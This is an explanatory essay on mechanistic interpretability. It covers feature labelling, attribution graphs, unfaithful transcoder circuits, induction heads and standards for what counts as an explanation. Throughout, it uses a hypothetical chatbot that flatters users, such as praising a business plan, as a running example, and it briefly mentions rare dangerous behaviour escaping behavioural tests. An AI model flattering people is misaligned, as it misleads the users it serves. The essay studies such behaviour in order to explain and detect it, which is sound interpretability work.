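A "say X" label describes a feature's effect, but researchers can also assign one based on where the feature is active, without measuring that effect. In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi (2025) sorted features by how they responded to a set of related prompts. He used rules to label a feature "say X" if it was in layer 7 or later and was consistently most active on words such as "is". X was a nearby content word, usually the one that followed.

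Naming a feature only by where it is active could give it the opposite of the right name. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that looks like another "say Austin" feature because it is typically active just before the word "Austin", but it makes the model less likely to write that word. They suspect, but are not sure, that features like this regulate the model's confidence.

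Birardi's evidence was only correlational. Birardi and Paulo later ran 45,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B that swapped one entity for another, described in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. They report that the labelled groups steered the model as predicted in all four areas of factual knowledge they tested.

Tracing connections can also separate features that seem to fit the same label. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results, describes two features that were active on the word "green" and promoted words for green. When researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other made no difference.

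The second feature connected mainly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, which web designers use, so the researchers tested it by asking the model for the hex value of green. Inhibiting the feature now changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. "Green" was too broad a name for the feature, and the researchers used its connections to narrow the name.

They tested whether this works more generally on ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature could change the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to be that one. The correct feature's position was scored from 0 for first place to 1 for last, so guessing would average 0.5. When Claude was given only the texts that activated each feature, the average was 0.457. Adding the tokens each feature promoted lowered it only to 0.446, while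 adding the connections instead lowered it to 0.381, and adding both lowered it to 0.355. The improvement is modest and the test was small, but the results suggest that connections carry information that the usual descriptions lack.

### Limits of the replacement model

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, in which transcoder features replace the original neurons. Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely one replacement model matched an 18-layer language model, using words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The two models predicted the same next token only half the time.

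To study a particular prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the two models' outputs match exactly. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the models reach the answer in the same way. The corrections also appear in the graph as nodes that nobody can interpret. In Birardi's graph for the Dallas example on Gemma-2-2B, 72 per cent of the prompt's influence on the answer passed through features. This fell to 57 per cent after he reduced the graph to the groups he had labelled.

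Some of the intervention results are guaranteed too. Lindsey and colleagues held activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so effects on features before that layer had to agree with the graph. They call this agreement trivial and treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. They also inhibited features by setting them to negative values, which the features never take in ordinary use.

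The replacement model may even leave out a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a small network whose mechanism the researchers designed. The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. It outputs 1 if a ≠ b and c ≠ d, and 0 otherwise.

The first layer has four neurons. One computes

e = max(0, a − b − 1),

which is 1 if a is 1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. The other neurons, f, g and h, do the same for b − a, c − d and d − c. The second layer then computes

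max(0, e + f + g + h − 1).

If both pairs differ, this is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one pair differs, it is 1 − 1 = 0.

According to the blog version of the study, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced this network's results perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table that mapped the inputs directly to the answer. Yet the real network stops working if researchers cut the connection between its layers. The transcoder's training encouraged this shortcut by penalising active features. Having an already active feature write to a later layer adds little to the penalty, whereas activating another feature there adds more.

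In the terms of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the lookup table is behaviourally faithful, because it gives the same outputs as the network, but not explanatorily faithful, because its intermediate steps are different.

It is harder to tell how often this happens in language models because nobody knows their true mechanisms. In graphs for Gemma 2 built with a cross-layer transcoder, features in the first two layers supplied nearly all the contribution to the chosen token. In graphs built with a separate transcoder for each layer, the contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers. This fits the idea that cross-layer transcoders skip steps.

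That bias would hide intermediate steps rather than create false ones, so it gives no reason to doubt the "Texas" step in Claude. It could, however, have exaggerated the direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) adds support by obtaining analogous results for one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies using a model's own neurons, without a transcoder.

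The published cases are also unusually successful. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanism.

### Induction heads

Researchers understand the mechanism of induction heads in more detail, partly because these attention heads appear in networks with only two layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. If the text so far has the form A B … A, an induction head attends to B, the token that followed A last time, and raises B's score as the next token.

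Suppose a story mentions Vera Lomax, and the text has just reached "Vera" again. A model that writes "Lomax" because of an induction head has continued a repeated sequence because of a head that continues repeated sequences. The explanation becomes more informative once it includes the earlier head that makes this possible:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. The activations at the first "Lomax" now record that the previous token was "Vera".
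2. In a later layer, at the second "Vera", the induction head searches for positions that record "Vera" as the previous token.
3. It finds the first "Lomax", attends to it, and copies information about that token to the current position.
4. The copied information raises the score of "Lomax" as the next token.

An attention head divides its attention by giving each position a match score s and then a share proportional to e^s, where e is about 2.718. Suppose there are 21 positions, with a match score of 6 for the first "Lomax" and 0 for the rest. The share that goes to "Lomax" is

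e⁶ / (e⁶ + 20) ≈ 403 / 423 ≈ 0.95.

Without the previous-token head, "Lomax" would no longer match, and its share would fall to 1/21, or about 0.05. If the story had also mentioned a Vera Finch, "Lomax" and "Finch" would both match, and each would get about 0.49.

Neither head can continue the sequence alone. The first only passes information one place along, and the second only finds a match and copies what is there. This explanation meets Cummins's standard well, because both abilities are simpler than the one they explain and the heads must work in that order.

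We can also use the mechanism to make predictions that don't follow from the label. A model with one layer of attention should not be able to form induction heads of this kind, because the second head needs information from an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues found that models with two or more layers, but not one-layer models, suddenly became better at using earlier text at about the point in training when induction heads appeared. They then changed the architecture so that the information used for matching at each position could include the preceding token. This made the first head unnecessary, and one-layer models showed the sudden improvement too.

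Olsson and colleagues also suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from examples or other text in its prompt. Their evidence for this was weaker, especially in large models, where it was mostly correlational. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later ablated heads in 12 language models and found that learning from worked examples depended mainly on the heads that produce function vectors, particularly in larger models. Many of these heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. The two-step mechanism still explains how a model continues "Vera", but not everything researchers once hoped it would.

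### Whether a label without a mechanism explains anything

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give four conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability. As they set them out in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the explanation must be about the network itself, refer to real entities in it, make testable predictions, and identify a continuous chain of causes leading step by step to the behaviour. Take the bare claim "the chatbot flattered the user because the flattery direction was active":

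- **About the network:** The claim passes, because it refers to something inside the network and not, for example, to the random choice of tokens.
- **Real entities:** It passes if "the flattery direction" names a vector whose strength researchers measured in that conversation. It fails if the phrase means whatever made the chatbot flatter.
- **Testable predictions:** It fails as it stands, because it doesn't specify a strength or a result. The rewritten version passes, since it predicts that holding v at 1 would have removed the exaggerated praise.
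- **Chain of causes:** It fails even after rewriting. It gives one cause and one effect, but not what strengthened v or how v changed the reply.

By this standard, even a well-tested claim about the flattery direction is not a mechanistic explanation, though it can still be an explanation of another kind. Woodward holds that an explanation should show how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. The rewritten claim does this for one quantity, while the Dallas graph does it for several and also shows how they combine.

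Ayonrinde and Jaburi also list virtues that make one explanation better than another. One, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. They score an explanation E by

log(probability of the data according to E) − complexity of E,

and call it hard to vary if no small change to E would improve the score. The bare flattery claim does poorly in the informal sense behind this formula. Changing "flattery" to "enthusiasm" makes it no more complex, and it fits the praise for the business plan equally well. But changing "Texas" to "California" in the explanation of Claude's answer makes it predict the wrong city.

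### When prediction and control are enough

Many people would say that a developer can use a label without knowing the mechanism behind it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. They knew what dose to give and what it usually did. Similarly, a developer who has shown on many kinds of prompt that subtracting v reduces flattery and does little harm can reasonably start subtracting it.

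Requiring a mechanism could also leave developers with very few explanations they can use. Birardi cites an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to analyse the graph for one prompt, and most of Lindsey and colleagues' attempts did not give a satisfying account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves count usefulness in practical tasks as a form of fruitfulness, one of the virtues they look for in an explanation.

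This view is right about situations similar to the ones researchers have tested. In other situations, a record of success is less helpful because the developer has to judge whether the new case is similar enough. A developer who had inhibited the second "green" feature only in questions about hex codes might wrongly expect that inhibiting it would stop Claude from calling grass green. The feature's connections to colour codes gave a reason to expect this failure.

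Knowing the mechanism also helps developers decide what to check after a change. If they retrain the chatbot and know that v affects the reply through two later attention heads, they can examine those heads first. Without that knowledge, they have to repeat the behavioural tests and hope that the prompts cover whatever has changed. That may be good enough for a mild fault such as excessive praise, but it is less reassuring for rare, dangerous behaviour, because the tests may not include the prompts that produce it.

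### Behaviour without a nameable feature

The label may also not apply to any part of the network. Researchers have good evidence that networks store some information as directions. The strong feature hypothesis is the further claim that everything a network does consists of operations on such directions, and that people can understand each direction on its own. If so, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely, and developers could search it for dangerous behaviour.

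A step in a computation need not correspond to anything in the text. A program that repeats a calculation ten times needs a counter, but the counter makes sense only to someone who knows what the program is doing. A network could have features like this, and researchers who looked only at the texts that activated them would probably find no pattern. A feature's meaning can also depend on the task. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas example responds to Texan law and government, but law and government had nothing to do with its contribution to "Austin".

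The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued more generally that a system can act as if it had a goal or followed a rule without any part of it representing that goal or rule. In his example, someone says of a chess program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. This accurately describes how the program plays, but nothing in the program represents the idea. The early queen moves result from many other steps, none of which is about bringing out the queen.

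Training could give a chatbot two habits, repeating the adjectives users apply to their own work and leaving objections until the end. Together they would produce a flattering reply to a proud author, though neither is a habit of flattery. Researchers might still find a vector that produces flattery when they add it to the chatbot's activations, and call it a "flattery vector", even though it plays no part in the chatbot's ordinary flattery.

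Functional analysis could explain this chatbot by citing the two habits and the components behind them, since it does not require any part to share its name with the behaviour. Other cases may have no short explanation. Lindsey and colleagues report that, even for fairly simple prompts, a faithful description of the mechanisms they studied apparently requires an overwhelmingly large graph.

### Where decomposition can stop

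We can ask how each part of an explanation works. Suppose a network recognises Arabic because it has an "Arabic" feature. Saying that the feature detects Arabic doesn't explain how it does so. It might respond to letters of the Arabic alphabet, in which case it would also respond to Persian, or it might depend on grammar.

Machamer, Darden and Craver observe that scientists stop explaining when they reach parts their field regards as unproblematic. Someone who studies the circulation of blood can say that the heart muscle contracts and leave the chemistry of contraction to others. Questions about how a neural network works must end eventually, because everything it does is arithmetic that researchers can inspect exactly. But a list of billions of multiplications would not help anyone understand why a chatbot praised a business plan.

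An explanation can therefore sensibly stop well above the level of arithmetic, at parts that researchers can describe without mentioning the behaviour they want to explain. For example, the previous-token head "copies information from each token to the next". This description doesn't mention repeated sequences, and it is precise enough for someone to write a program that does the same thing. People may still want to know how the head finds the previous token, but they don't need to know this to understand why the model wrote "Lomax".

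The method Lindsey and colleagues used takes the model's attention patterns as given, so the Dallas graph shows that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt but not why the model moved it there. That missing step could be an important part of the explanation.

For the flattery direction v, suppose researchers find that phrases such as "my life's work" activate a feature for personal investment in a project. That feature strengthens v, and later layers use v to raise the score of "brilliant". The researchers can describe each step without mentioning flattery, and test them by replacing "my life's work" with "a plan I found online". But if the explanation included a component called "decides to flatter", they would have to explain that component too, because its name only restates the behaviour they set out to explain.
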